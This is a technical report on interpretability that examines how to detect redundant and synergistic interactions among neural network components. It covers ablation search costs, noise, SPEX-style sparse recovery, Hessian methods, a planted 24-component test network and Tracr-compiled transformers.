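The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Whether these are too many to test depends on how long each test takes. Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds to test one set of ablated heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 120 multiple-choice questions and one GPU. At that speed, testing 10,296 pairs would take less than five hours. Testing all pairs of Llama's 1,024 heads would take about ten days, and all groups of three almost ten years.

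The number of combinations is therefore little obstacle to testing pairs of large components, but it is a serious obstacle for bigger groups or smaller components. For example, the 17,216 filters that Ghorbani and Zou ranked in Inception-v3 form about 148 million pairs.

Strong pairs may also be rare, which makes false alarms a problem. If 36 of the 10,296 pairs interacted and the search flagged every pair whose J differed from zero at the 5% level, it would also flag about 513 other pairs by chance. Fewer than 7% of the flagged pairs would actually interact. Requiring J to be 3.9 standard errors from zero, instead of about 2, reduces the expected number of false alarms to one but takes roughly four times as many inputs per pair. For groups of three, the threshold rises only to about 4.75 standard errors, so rarity adds much less computation than the number of groups does.

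Nobody knows how rare strong pairs are in trained networks, because most studies test only pairs that they have some reason to suspect.

### Noise

Let y be the measured score, with subscripts for the ablated components. Then

c({i}) = y_∅ − y_i,

J(i,j) = y_i + y_j − y_∅ − y_ij.

If each score has an independent error with variance σ², a single effect has variance 2σ² and J has variance 4σ², so measuring J as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many inputs. The term for a group of three combines eight scores, so its variance is 8σ².

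But the errors are rarely independent, because experimenters normally run the same inputs through all four versions of the network, and an input that is easy for one version tends to be easy for the others. If every two of the four scores have correlation ρ, the variance of a single effect becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ) and the variance of J becomes 4σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, both variances fall by a factor of ten. The variance of J drops from 4σ² to 0.4σ², which is still twice that of a single effect.

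The four runs form six pairs, of which four differ in one ablated component and two differ in both. Aghilar and colleagues prove that reusing the same random replacement values in all four runs reduces the variance of J if the covariances of the four pairs that differ in one component add up to more than those of the other two.

In practice, noise seems to be a minor obstacle for pairs of components. With 1,000 pairs of prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could distinguish a J of −0.004 from zero.

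Incomplete sampling matters more for measures that depend on extremes. Aghilar and colleagues base their synergy score on the set of working components in which a component contributes most. A search that samples only some sets may miss that one. Apart from noise, the synergy score can therefore only be too low, and the score for what a component contributes in every context can only be too high. As a result, an incomplete search makes synergistic components look more self-sufficient than they are.

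### What the hardness results assume

Parity, the odd-or-even task, is the standard example of a pattern that is hard to learn, because knowing all but one of the relevant bits does not help predict the answer. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that a learner that can only request approximate averages over random examples cannot learn parities efficiently, because it would need exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones. No efficient method is known for learning parities from individual random examples either, if some labels are wrong and the number of relevant bits can be large.

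Learning parity is much easier when the experimenter can choose the inputs. Without noise, flipping one bit at a time identifies the bits that matter, and Goldreich and Levin showed in 1989 that the noisy problem also becomes tractable. The hardness of parity is therefore a good reason not to rely on passive observation or purely random ablations, but it doesn't imply that every intervention will fail.

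The difficulty also depends on the replacement value. If ablation replaces bits with random ones, ablating any relevant bit lowers a parity network's accuracy to chance, which is easy to notice. Random ablations produce the hard-to-learn pattern only if they flip the bits, so that ablating each additional relevant bit switches the answer between right and wrong.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of ordinary units. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard or harder, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Under another standard conjecture, many versions stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small. Many are also hard to approximate.

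These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be far from it. Adolfi and colleagues also find that some more modest versions of the problems are tractable. The results apply to circuits in general rather than to synergy specifically. They mainly rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network. Most circuit-discovery algorithms are heuristics, although *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees.

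### Ablating many components at once

One way to avoid testing every pair is to test a component against a whole group. To find S1's partner, an experimenter can take half of the other components, call them H, and compute

J(S1,H) = c(S1 and H) − c(S1) − c(H).

If S1 interacts only with S2, the result is −3 when H contains S2 and 0 when it does not. We can therefore find the partner among 143 candidates in at most eight rounds by repeatedly halving the group that contains it. In a real model, though, ablating 70 heads at once may destroy the behaviour, and positive and negative interactions within H can cancel.

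Sparse recovery searches for all the interactions at once. Each run with a different set of ablated components gives one equation for the unknown effects of single components, pairs and larger groups. Solving for these effects normally requires as many equations as unknowns, but far fewer can be enough if almost all the unknowns are zero and the ablated sets are varied enough.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the score as

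f = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of members of T that work),

where the sum runs over every possible group T. For a pair, F(T) equals −¼ of J, averaged over all working and ablated states of the other components. SPEX assumes that only a few values of F(T) are large and that most of these belong to groups of fewer than five.

SPEX chooses its ablations so that each of 256 bins holds the sum of some of the F(T) values. If only a few values are large, many bins contain just one large value. Reversing the states of selected components changes the sign of F(T) whenever T contains an odd number of them, so the pattern of sign changes identifies T. Kang and colleagues choose the reversals using an error-correcting code, which allows for some noise. Once SPEX has identified a value, it subtracts that value from the other bins and looks for more.

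With the paper's settings, this takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs for n components. For 144 heads, that is about 27,500 runs. Testing every pair would take fewer, but these runs also cover the 481 million groups of five. For 1,024 heads, it takes about 38,000 runs, while testing every pair would take 524,000.

Averaging over many states keeps the noise in F(T) low. The terms used elsewhere in this report add and subtract just a few scores, so they are more sensitive to noise. Kang and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm based on such terms failed in practice because it amplified noise.

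The average can also hide an interaction. In the network that scores 3 points if at least two of its three components work, J for each pair is +3 when the third component works and −3 when it is ablated, so the average is 0. SPEX would report effects for single components and a term for all three, but no pair interactions.

### Using small interactions to find larger ones

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important group usually has important subgroups. Their method, ProxySPEX, ablates random sets and fits the scores with gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. It then calculates F(T) from the fitted trees. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs.

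The researchers first checked the assumption on two tasks, judging film reviews and matching captions to images. For each large interaction, they measured what share of the groups formed by removing one member were also among the largest interactions. The average share was above 80%.

A group whose members are all needed satisfies the hierarchy perfectly. If five components contribute 3 points only when all five are present, F(T) has the same size for all 32 subsets of the five. ProxySPEX is therefore well suited to ordinary AND-type synergy. It did worse on an artificial function made of ten parity terms, each with five members and no effects from smaller groups.

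Butler and colleagues also tried ProxySPEX on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, set 5,000 random subsets to zero, one subset at a time, and recorded the model's accuracy on US history questions for each. They repeated this for early, middle and late layers. Models pruned with ProxySPEX answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with a purely additive method. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted variation in later layers.

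Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so these interactions cannot come from one head feeding into another. But the experiment scales up the remaining heads' outputs to compensate for the missing ones, which itself creates some interaction. With 16 of 32 heads left, the scaling factor is 2, and removing another head raises it to about 2.13, which changes the contribution of every remaining head in that layer. The floor and ceiling on accuracy also create interactions. Better pruning shows that the fitted interactions help predict performance, but not that any particular pair of heads works together.

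### Adding components in random order

Shamail and McWhite compute their L-score by adding features one at a time in random order. Every order provides data on every pair, because one member always comes before the other. Sampling k orders of n features takes about k × n evaluations and avoids testing all n! orders. For 144 heads and 144 orders, that would be 20,736 evaluations.

The method assumes that a pair's pattern remains visible when other features are added before, between and after its members. This held in the small artificial data sets, where the other features were irrelevant. When the target was the product of three features, a plot of all three contributions showed that the error fell substantially only when the last of the three was added, regardless of the order. The pair scores alone did not show that all three were necessary.

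A language model would be a harder case. The first components restored to a fully ablated network may have no effect because so much else is missing. A pair's contribution then appears only in orders that restore most of the network before completing the pair.

### Curvature

An experimenter with access to a network's gradients can look for interactions without ablating anything. The gradient of the term 3·s1·s2 with respect to s1 is 3·s2. Lowering s2 from 1 to 0.9 lowers this gradient from 3 to 2.7. The gradient changes by 3 per unit of s2, which is −J for this pair.

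The Hessian is the table of these rates for every pair of components. A Hessian-vector product measures how every component's gradient changes when the network moves slightly in a chosen direction, and it takes only a few times as much compute as a gradient. Moving S2 alone reveals every component that interacts with it, so 144 products would cover all the pairs among 144 components. If few pairs interact, directions that move several components together can identify them with fewer products.

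The main assumption is that curvature near the intact state predicts what happens after a full ablation. This holds exactly for the product, but it fails for the AND gate in Chen, Yang and colleagues' tiny transformer, which computes max(0, x − 1) from the sum x of two heads. With both heads working, x is 2 and the function is linear around that point, so the Hessian is 0 even though J is −1.

### A planted test with 64 components

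Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested sparse recovery and Hessian-vector products on an artificial system with known interactions. Its 64 components form 2,016 pairs, giving 2,080 possible terms. Only four are real: two single effects, a pair that imitates redundancy or self-repair, and a pair whose members have no effect on their own. Erramilli pushed several components by chosen amounts instead of ablating them.

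Erramilli also proves that no first-order measurement can detect a pair of the last kind, because both gradients and both single effects are zero, as they would be without the interaction. Whether such a pair is redundant or synergistic depends on the starting point. In the intact seven-part network, R1 and R2 are the pair with no single effects. S1 and S2 have no single effects only when both start out ablated. The proof therefore explains why ordinary ablation studies can miss redundancy and why studies that restore components can miss synergy.

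With 256 low-noise measurements, a sparse-recovery method that included pair terms predicted new combinations almost perfectly. Every method without pair terms explained less than half of the variation. Erramilli then looked for the smallest number of measurements needed to explain at least 95% of the variation and find at least 99% of the true pairs, averaged over trials.

| Method | Push of size 5 | Push of size 8 |
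|---|---|---|
| Pushing several components together | 64 | 72 |
| Hessian-vector products, plus one gradient | 12 | 24 |
| Testing every pair | 2,016 | 2,016 |

Hessian-vector products save less than the last row suggests, since 64 of them would give the whole Hessian. Prediction also requires the gradient, because with pair terms alone the method found the right pairs but explained only 36% of the variation at size 5 and 60% at size 8.

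Finding a pair was easier than estimating its strength. With 96 combined pushes of size 5, the method still found the right pairs when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but its predictions were good only when the standard deviation was 0.01 or less. With pushes of size 8, the limits were 0.2 for finding pairs and 0.05 for good predictions.

Poorly chosen combinations cause a different kind of error. If two components always change together, the data cannot separate their individual effects from their interaction. Erramilli gave an irrelevant component the same pattern of pushes as a real one, and testing on new combinations helped reject the false explanation. The study did not test the harder case of a false pair that follows the same pattern as a true one.

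The test shows that these methods can work when their assumptions hold. Erramilli chose the right components in advance and made only four terms nonzero. He also used an exactly quadratic response, so there were no groups larger than pairs to find, and local curvature gave the full interaction.

### One trained model that needed interactions and one that did not

Erramilli next predicted the effects of ablations in the IOI circuit. The study used 240 combinations of ablated heads from three known groups: the 3 name movers, the 8 backups and the 2 negative name movers. The first predictive model gave each group its own effect, which could vary in any way with the number of heads ablated. Erramilli then added interactions between groups and tested the predictions on combinations not used for fitting.

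| Interactions included | Average error in logit difference | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 75.2% |
| Name movers and backups | 0.377 | 77.4% |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 0.259 | 88.7% |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.386 | 75.4% |
| All three | 0.236 | 90.7% |

The most useful interaction was between the name movers and the negative name movers. Averaged over eight sentence formats, ablating the negative name movers raised the logit difference by 2.27. Ablating both groups together raised it by only 0.14, whereas their separate effects add up to a rise of 1.97, so J is +1.83. The negative name movers act against the name that the name movers copy, so they lower the logit difference much less when little has been copied.

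The backup interaction had a J of about +1.08, but accounting for it hardly improved prediction. Erramilli deliberately included many combinations with at least two of the three name movers ablated. However, that J comes from ablating both groups completely, and the tested combinations may rarely have come close to doing so. A strong interaction can therefore contribute little to average accuracy, so average accuracy is a poor way to look for rare synergy.

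The second study used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its tendency to refuse a request. Erramilli pushed the model's activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, that separated harmful from harmless prompts. The directions' individual effects explained 98.29% of the variation in refusal across new combinations of pushes. Adding terms for all 28 pairs raised this only to 98.35% and did not reduce the average error.

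Neither study shows that a search can find synergy in a trained model. The IOI study started from known groups, and all three of its interactions were positive. The Qwen study used graded pushes instead of ablations. Interactions shrink faster than single effects as the pushes get smaller, so additive responses to modest pushes do not imply that the effects of full ablations would be additive.

### Are interactions few and small in practice?

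A search is manageable if trained networks contain few interactions and most involve only two or three components. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues provide the broadest support for this pattern. In the tasks Butler and colleagues examined, about 200 values of F(T) were enough to describe a model's response to masked inputs, even though the inputs had dozens or hundreds of parts. But most of this evidence comes from masking words, sentences and image patches, and attention heads may not interact the same way.

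*Perturbation Probing* (2026) ablated pairs of neurons from different layers, chosen from the most important neurons in two language models (184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B). For each prompt, it compared the sum of the pair interactions with how far the prediction from single neurons fell short. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so the paper kept its additive ranking. However, with 16 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.6. Strong positive and negative interactions can also cancel in the sum.

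There is also evidence of interactions among more than two components. In Erramilli's IOI study, the three pair terms did not fully account for the effect of ablating all three groups. The remaining three-way term was 0.32 with mean ablation and 0.60 with zero ablation, roughly 9% and 17% of the sum of the pair terms. Each group also contains several heads, so the terms for pairs of groups include interactions among more than two heads.

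GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found a four-way interaction in the input, between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, perhaps because those words together resemble the original puzzle.

The number and size of the interactions also depend on whether researchers measure them from the intact network or the fully ablated one. Suppose again that five components contribute 3 points only when all of them work. Measured from the ablated network, there is one interaction term, for the whole group. Measured from the intact network, there are 31 terms, one for each component, pair and larger group. Each has a magnitude of 3 points, and the sign alternates with group size. For five perfect copies, the counts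 are reversed, with one term from the intact network and 31 from the ablated one. Researchers who claim that interactions are sparse therefore need to state their starting point, and a method that relies on sparsity may suit synergistic components but not redundant ones, or the reverse.

Similarly, the choice of components affects whether a computation appears synergistic. Erramilli gives the example of a network that must detect the letter A followed by B. If one component already represents "A followed by B", its effect adds to the output. If the analyst can intervene only on "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", the same computation appears as an interaction between two components. Dividing a network into smaller components can therefore reveal more synergy, but it also increases the number of pairs to search.

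## A 24-component test network with hidden roles

Nobody has a complete list of the redundant and synergistic pairs in a trained network, so a search that finds no synergy may have missed some. An experimenter can check this in a network built with known roles. Tomaszewski built one with 24 components, hid their roles from a learning program, and tested how many the program could recover from a limited number of interventions. The program recovered critical, redundant and replaceable components to varying degrees, but almost none of the synergy.

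### The network and its effect measure

The input is a list of 12 random numbers. A fixed circuit turns them into a logit and then into a probability p. Its components have these roles:

| Role | Number | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 components | each makes a large contribution of its own |
| Redundant | 3 pairs | the pair's module works if either member works |
| Synergistic | 3 pairs | the pair's module works only if both members work |
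| Replaceable | 2 target–donor pairs | the donor is an idle duplicate of the target |
| Peripheral | 3 components | each makes a weak contribution |
| Neutral | 2 components | nothing reads their output |

Tomaszewski repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds (starting numbers for the random number generator). Each seed shuffled the components' labels, so the learner could not infer a component's role from its label. Before the learner received any data, a check on 60,000 inputs confirmed that every role had the intended effects.

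The ablation effect is the average squared change in the output probability, divided by the normal variance of that probability:

c(A) = E[(p_∅ − p_A)²] / Var(p_∅).

Here p_∅ is the intact network's output and p_A is its output with the components in A ablated. The effect is 0 if ablation never changes the output, and 1 if it does as much damage as replacing the output on every input with its average. Computing the effect doesn't require correct answers, because the ablated network is compared only with the intact one.

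### The 88 interventions

For each seed, the learner received the results of 88 interventions: 24 single ablations (one per component), 56 joint ablations of pairs, and 8 substitutions, in which one component took another's place. The 56 pairs were about a fifth of the 276 possible pairs.

The 56 pairs were selected by a fixed recipe that gave a weight of 40% to similar connections, 25% to correlated activations, 20% to large single effects and 15% to chance. One redundant pair, one synergistic pair and one target–donor pair were always held out, along with a quarter of the remaining pairs and half of the candidate substitutions. Tomaszewski ran the held-out interventions only after fixing the learner's predictions, so their results could not have influenced the learner.

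The learner used these results to predict the damage from interventions it had not been trained on. Its inputs were general properties of components and pairs, such as their connections, activations and single effects. The learner is a statistical model separate from the network, although Tomaszewski presents this as a network learning by experimenting on itself. In the two later experiments, the learner uses gradient-boosted trees, the same type of model that ProxySPEX fits to ablation results.

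### Which roles the learner recovered

For critical components, the score is the AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier. The other three scores are average precision. For each true pair in the ranked list, precision is the share of true pairs among all pairs down to and including that one. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the three true pairs rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.6.

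| Role | Learner with pair data | Single effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (AUROC) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Replaceable (average precision) | 0.746 | 0.064 |
| Redundant (average precision) | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Synergistic (average precision) | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The perfect score for critical components means that every critical component ranked above every member of a synergistic pair. Weight size and a gradient-based score also achieved this. The critical components are stronger, so the network does not test whether a method would misclassify a component like S1 as one that works alone.

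The learner gave the right sign of J to 58 of the 60 redundant pairs in the 20 seeds (96.7%) but to only 18.3% of the synergistic ones. A learner that called every J positive would get all the redundant pairs right and all the synergistic ones wrong, and this learner came close to doing that. Most of its success on redundant pairs could therefore come from a general tendency to predict positive values. The average precision of 0.541 is better evidence that the learner can detect redundancy, because this score depends on ranking redundant pairs above other pairs.

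### What the baseline of 0.011 means

The comparison method predicts the damage from ablating a pair by adding the two single effects, so it gives every pair a J of exactly 0 and cannot rank them. Under a common convention, which scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* uses, tied items enter the list together. All 276 pairs therefore enter at once, and because 3 of them are true, the average precision is 3/276 = 0.01087. We calculated this value ourselves, and it matches the baseline that Tomaszewski reports for both redundancy and synergy. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of forecasting rare events, derives the same rule that a constant score achieves the base rate on average.

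Beating this baseline is therefore no more than beating chance, and it's a lenient version of chance. A list in random order does better on average, because a true pair that happens to land near the top raises the score a lot, while one near the bottom costs little. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, gives the example of five documents, two of them relevant. The base rate is 0.40, but the ten possible orderings average 0.593. For a list of N items with m true ones, a formula from Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, gives an average of

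(1/N) × [N(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H_N(N − m)/(N − 1)], where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With N = 276 and m = 3, this is about 0.030. The learner's synergy score, 0.016, is above the tied baseline but only about half the average for random ordering. Its redundancy score is about 18 times the random average, so that result holds with either baseline.

The match with 3/276 also shows that the ranking covered all the pairs, including the 56 whose joint effects the learner had seen. Up to two of the three redundant pairs in each seed could have been among those 56. If one of those redundant pairs ranks first, average precision is above 0.33, and if two take the top places, it is above 0.67. An average of 0.541 could therefore come largely from pairs the learner had seen, so it is not clear evidence that the learner can predict redundancy in unseen pairs.

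The same reasoning shows that no synergistic pair ranked first in any seed, even though up to two per seed were available for measurement. A single first-place ranking would have raised the average over the 20 seeds to at least 0.023, and the reported average was lower. If the 56 pairs had been drawn at random, about 7 of the 20 seeds would have included at least one synergistic pair. Either the recipe rarely included synergistic pairs, or the learner was given some and still did not rank them highly. Counting the synergistic pairs among those measured would show which explanation is right, and this needs no new experiment because Tomaszewski stored a catalogue of every intervention.

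### A joint ablation reveals both kinds of pair

Let s be the effect of stopping an idealised module completely. As in the seven-part network, the two kinds of pair then have opposite values of J:

J for the synergistic pair = s − s − s = −s

J for the redundant pair = s − 0 − 0 = +s

Squaring the change and converting logits to probabilities do not affect this result, because the output is the same whether a synergistic pair loses one member or both. Measuring the joint effect therefore reveals both kinds of pair equally well.

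The reported errors suggest that these interactions would also be easy to distinguish from the rest. The additive rule's error in predicting the effect of a joint ablation is the absolute value of J. It averaged 0.004 over all held-out interventions, but 0.054 over the cases Tomaszewski held out because of their interactions. Measuring the remaining 220 pairs would probably have been enough to find all three synergistic pairs in each seed.

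The learner therefore failed at prediction. It had to identify three synergistic pairs among 276 after seeing 56 pairs, of which at most two were synergistic. Rarity alone cannot explain why it did so much worse on synergy than on redundancy, because redundant pairs were just as rare and one of them was also held out.

### The learning curve

The second experiment tested whether more pair data improve the predictions. It used 30 new seeds and no substitutions. The learner always had the 24 single effects, while the number of measured pairs rose from 4 to 56. The pairs were drawn at random, and each larger set contained the smaller ones.

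| | 4 pairs | 56 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on held-out pairs | 0.0335 | 0.0148 |
| Rank correlation with true effects | 0.629 | 0.883 |

With more pairs, the error fell in 28 of the 30 seeds and the rank correlation rose in 29. Twenty seeds had already made at least half of their improvement by 14 pairs.

Most of this improvement probably has little to do with interactions. Nearly all pairs in the network are close to additive, so the learner may mainly be approaching the accuracy that the additive rule reaches without any pair data. In the first experiment, the additive rule's average error on held-out interventions was 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the learner. That experiment used other seeds, but 0.0148 is still nearly four times as large as 0.004. On the deliberately held-out redundant and synergistic pairs, the learner's error also fell on average, but the trend was not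 statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Geneticists have run into a similar problem when predicting how activating two genes together affects a cell. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* compares simple baselines with several large models trained on 100 single-gene changes and 62 double ones. The baselines predicted the effects of other double changes at least as well as the large models did. When most combinations are nearly additive, a low average error is weak evidence that a model has learned interactions.

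A control in Tomaszewski's third experiment shows that the learner used the pair data. Shuffling the 56 joint effects among the measured pairs raised the average error from 0.014 to 0.074. But the learner would need each effect matched to the right pair even to learn that joint effects are roughly additive, so this control does not show whether it also learned how components interact.

### Choosing which pair to disable

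The third experiment also tested whether the predictions lead to better decisions. In each of nine decisions per seed, a policy had to disable one of six candidate pairs and do as little damage as possible. Regret measures how far the choice fell short:

regret = (damage from the chosen pair − least possible damage) / (greatest possible damage − least possible damage).

Regret ranges from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst. Three decisions depended on redundancy, three on synergy, and three were general cases for comparison. One policy followed the learner's predictions and another added the measured single effects.

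| Type of decision | Additive rule | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.329 | 0.012 |
| Synergy | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| General | 0.006 | 0.211 |
| All nine | 0.286 | 0.261 |

The learner did better than random choice, which had an average regret of 0.383. Its overall advantage over the additive rule was not statistically significant, and it found the best pair less often than that rule did (27% versus 33%).

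Decisions involving redundant and synergistic pairs are probably not equally hard, which may explain part of the gap between 0.012 and 0.561. A redundant pair looks safer to disable than it is, because its single effects are small. A policy only has to avoid that pair, since any reasonably harmless alternative among the other five gives a low regret. A synergistic pair does less damage than its single effects suggest, so the policy may have to pick exactly that pair. Suppose each member has a single effect of 0.04. The additive rule predicts damage of 0.08, but the true damage is 0.04 because disabling the second member adds none. If the next-best candidate does damage of 0.06, the synergistic pair is the right choice.

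### Possible causes of the failure

Tomaszewski lists five possible causes without choosing among them: how the learner describes components, the learner itself, the choice of pairs to measure, the effect measure, and the form of the synergy.

The method of choosing pairs in the first experiment may have worsened the learner's trouble with synergy, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The learner still had trouble with synergy in the third experiment, which drew its 56 pairs at random. The first experiment's method favoured pairs with similar connections and correlated activations, which would favour redundant pairs if their members resemble each other. In the second experiment, the learner did not learn faster with this method than with random choice, and it often did worse when there were few pairs.

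Choosing pairs at random often supplies no examples of synergy. With one synergistic pair held out, a random draw of 56 pairs misses both of the others about 63% of the time. The same is true of redundant pairs, so a learner that handles redundancy in most seeds must be relying partly on something other than examples of it.

That suggests the descriptions are responsible. Members of a redundant pair have small single effects, and they stand out if they also have similar connections or activations. A donor is a duplicate of its target, which may explain the high score for replaceability. Members of a synergistic pair need not resemble each other, as with the independent bits of an exclusive-or, and their single effects do not identify their partners. The six synergistic components in the network form 15 pairs, of which only 3 are synergistic. A learner that knew which six components were involved,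 but not how they were paired, could rank those 15 pairs first in random order and would average about 0.33 by the formula above. The actual score was 0.016, so the learner failed even to identify the six components.

Without useful descriptions, the known values of J are of very little use for predicting the missing ones. The values can be arranged in a table with a row and a column for each component, and filling in the missing cells is called matrix completion. This can work very well when rows resemble one another, but *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) points out that a table that is zero almost everywhere can't be recovered without seeing nearly all of it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the extreme case of a table with a single nonzero cell. Its structure is as simple as possible, but finding that cell may require checking every one. In Tomaszewski's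 network, each synergistic component has exactly one partner, so its row contains one large negative value, and the rest of the row doesn't show where it is.

Trained networks may be easier in this respect, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that interaction effects can appear among every pair and subset of patched components. If several early components interacted similarly with the same group of later ones, their values of J would form a solid block in the table, and an analyst who had measured half of the block could guess the rest fairly well. A method that fails on isolated pairs could still succeed on such a block.

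### How the learner could produce the wrong sign

Errors in the learner's predictions could also explain much of the pattern. The learner predicts the joint effect of a pair, and J is that prediction minus the single effects, so any error in the prediction carries over to J. In the first experiment the average error was 0.027, half the size of the average interaction in the deliberately held-out cases.

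Such errors need not be random. Statistical models trained on few examples tend to pull their predictions towards the average. Suppose the average pair has a joint effect of 0.10, and a learner that knows nothing about interactions adds the single effects and then moves halfway towards 0.10. With invented numbers, the result is:

| Pair | Single effects | Predicted joint effect | Predicted J | True J |
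|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 and 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Synergistic | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.09 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Two critical components | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two neutral components | 0 and 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

This learner gets the sign right for redundant pairs but wrong for synergistic ones, and it ranks pairs of critical components as the most synergistic. This behavior fits the reported signs and would also help explain a synergy score below that of random ordering.

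Two other results support the same conclusion. In the general decisions, where addition is nearly perfect, the learner's regret was 0.211, so it had not fully learned to add. On the deliberately held-out cases of the first experiment, the learner's average error was 0.021 when it was trained without any pair data and 0.028 when it had seen 56 pairs. If low error on these cases came from knowing about interactions, the version that had seen pairs should have had the lower error.

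Pulling towards the average gives two neutral components the same J as a redundant pair, so it cannot by itself explain how the learner reached 0.541 for redundancy. The learner also needed information from similarity or from having measured some of the pairs.

The effect measure probably matters less. It does not hide synergy when someone measures the joint effect, as the algebra shows. But it squares the change in output, so a component that changes the output three times as much has nine times the measured effect. Critical components therefore dominate the data, and the learner may focus on them and neglect the smaller differences that would reveal synergy. The form of the synergy probably matters less too. Any module that stops completely when it loses either member gives J = −s, whatever it computes. The form can affect the learner's predictions only through the descriptions, for example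 by making the members' activations more or less alike.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Tomaszewski ruled out adjusting the method after seeing the failure, to keep the reported results a fair test. A new experiment could start by measuring J for all 276 pairs in each seed and ranking them. If the synergistic pairs did not rank highest, the problem would be in the effect measure or the way the modules were built, and changing the learner would help little.

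If they did, the next step would be to change one part of the prediction task at a time and score only pairs the learner had not measured.

| Change | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Include two synergistic and two redundant pairs in every training set | choice of pairs |
| Train the learner to predict J instead of the joint effect | learner |
| Tell the learner which components feed the same later part | descriptions |
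| Measure the change in the logit without squaring it | effect measure |
| Vary how strongly the members' activations correlate | form of the synergy |

Predicting J directly seems the most promising change to the learner. The learner would then start from the additive rule, and pulling its predictions towards the average would move J towards zero for nearly every pair instead of creating false interactions between critical components. The extra description needs more care because it nearly gives away the answer. In this network it would presumably also link the members of redundant pairs, so the learner would still need single effects to tell the two roles apart.

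Changing one part at a time could still miss changes that only help in combination. For example, the learner may need both descriptions that distinguish synergistic pairs from others and examples to learn from. The five changes can be combined in 32 ways, and the network is small enough to run every combination on the same seeds. Redundancy scores from those runs would show whether a change helps the learner predict synergy in particular or improves its predictions in general.

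## Compiled and trained networks with known circuits

Tomaszewski fixed each component's role by wiring the network by hand. Researchers have also compiled programs into transformer weights, which fixes the mechanism exactly. Others have trained transformers to follow a circuit chosen in advance, which fixes only what the training procedure checks. Small networks have also been trained on functions simple enough to analyse completely, but this fixes only the function, and the network may compute it in an unexpected way.

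### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. The compiler works out which variables depend on which and what values each can take. It then builds a block for every operation and places each block in a layer after the blocks it depends on. It gives each variable dimensions of the residual stream that no other variable uses in any layer.

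Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program sets a variable called is_x to 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token, then averages is_x over the current position and all earlier ones. The compiled network has two attention layers, each followed by an MLP block. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and the answer.

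| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | – | – | – | – |
| First MLP block writes is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer writes the fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP block | – | – | – | – |

The first and last layers do nothing, so they are neutral components. The two middle layers form a chain, so J between them equals minus the effect of ablating either one alone. Denoising either one restores the full answer if the corrupted input is the same length as the clean input.

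### Why the compiled programs show so little interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT, the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects, in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. In 99 of the programs, INT was below 10⁻⁵ in magnitude for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output. In GPT-2 small, by comparison, INT for the name mover head L9H9 is −2.28 on the IOI task.

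The separate dimensions explain the result. Each operation reads only the variables the program gives it, so patching a component affects only the operations that use its output. INT can differ from zero only if one of those operations also uses something else that the corrupted input changes. Otherwise, the component's effect and the effect of everything else add.

Comparing two counts is an exception. Suppose a program outputs 1 if the input contains more a's than b's, and 0 otherwise. The clean input has three a's and one b, and the corrupted input has one a and three b's. Noising the count of a's makes both counts one, and denoising it makes both counts three. The program outputs 0 for both ties, so the noising effect is 1, the denoising effect is 0 and INT is +1, as in an AND gate. If the program instead outputs 1 when there are at least as many a's as b's, both ties give 1 and INT is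 −1, as in an OR gate.

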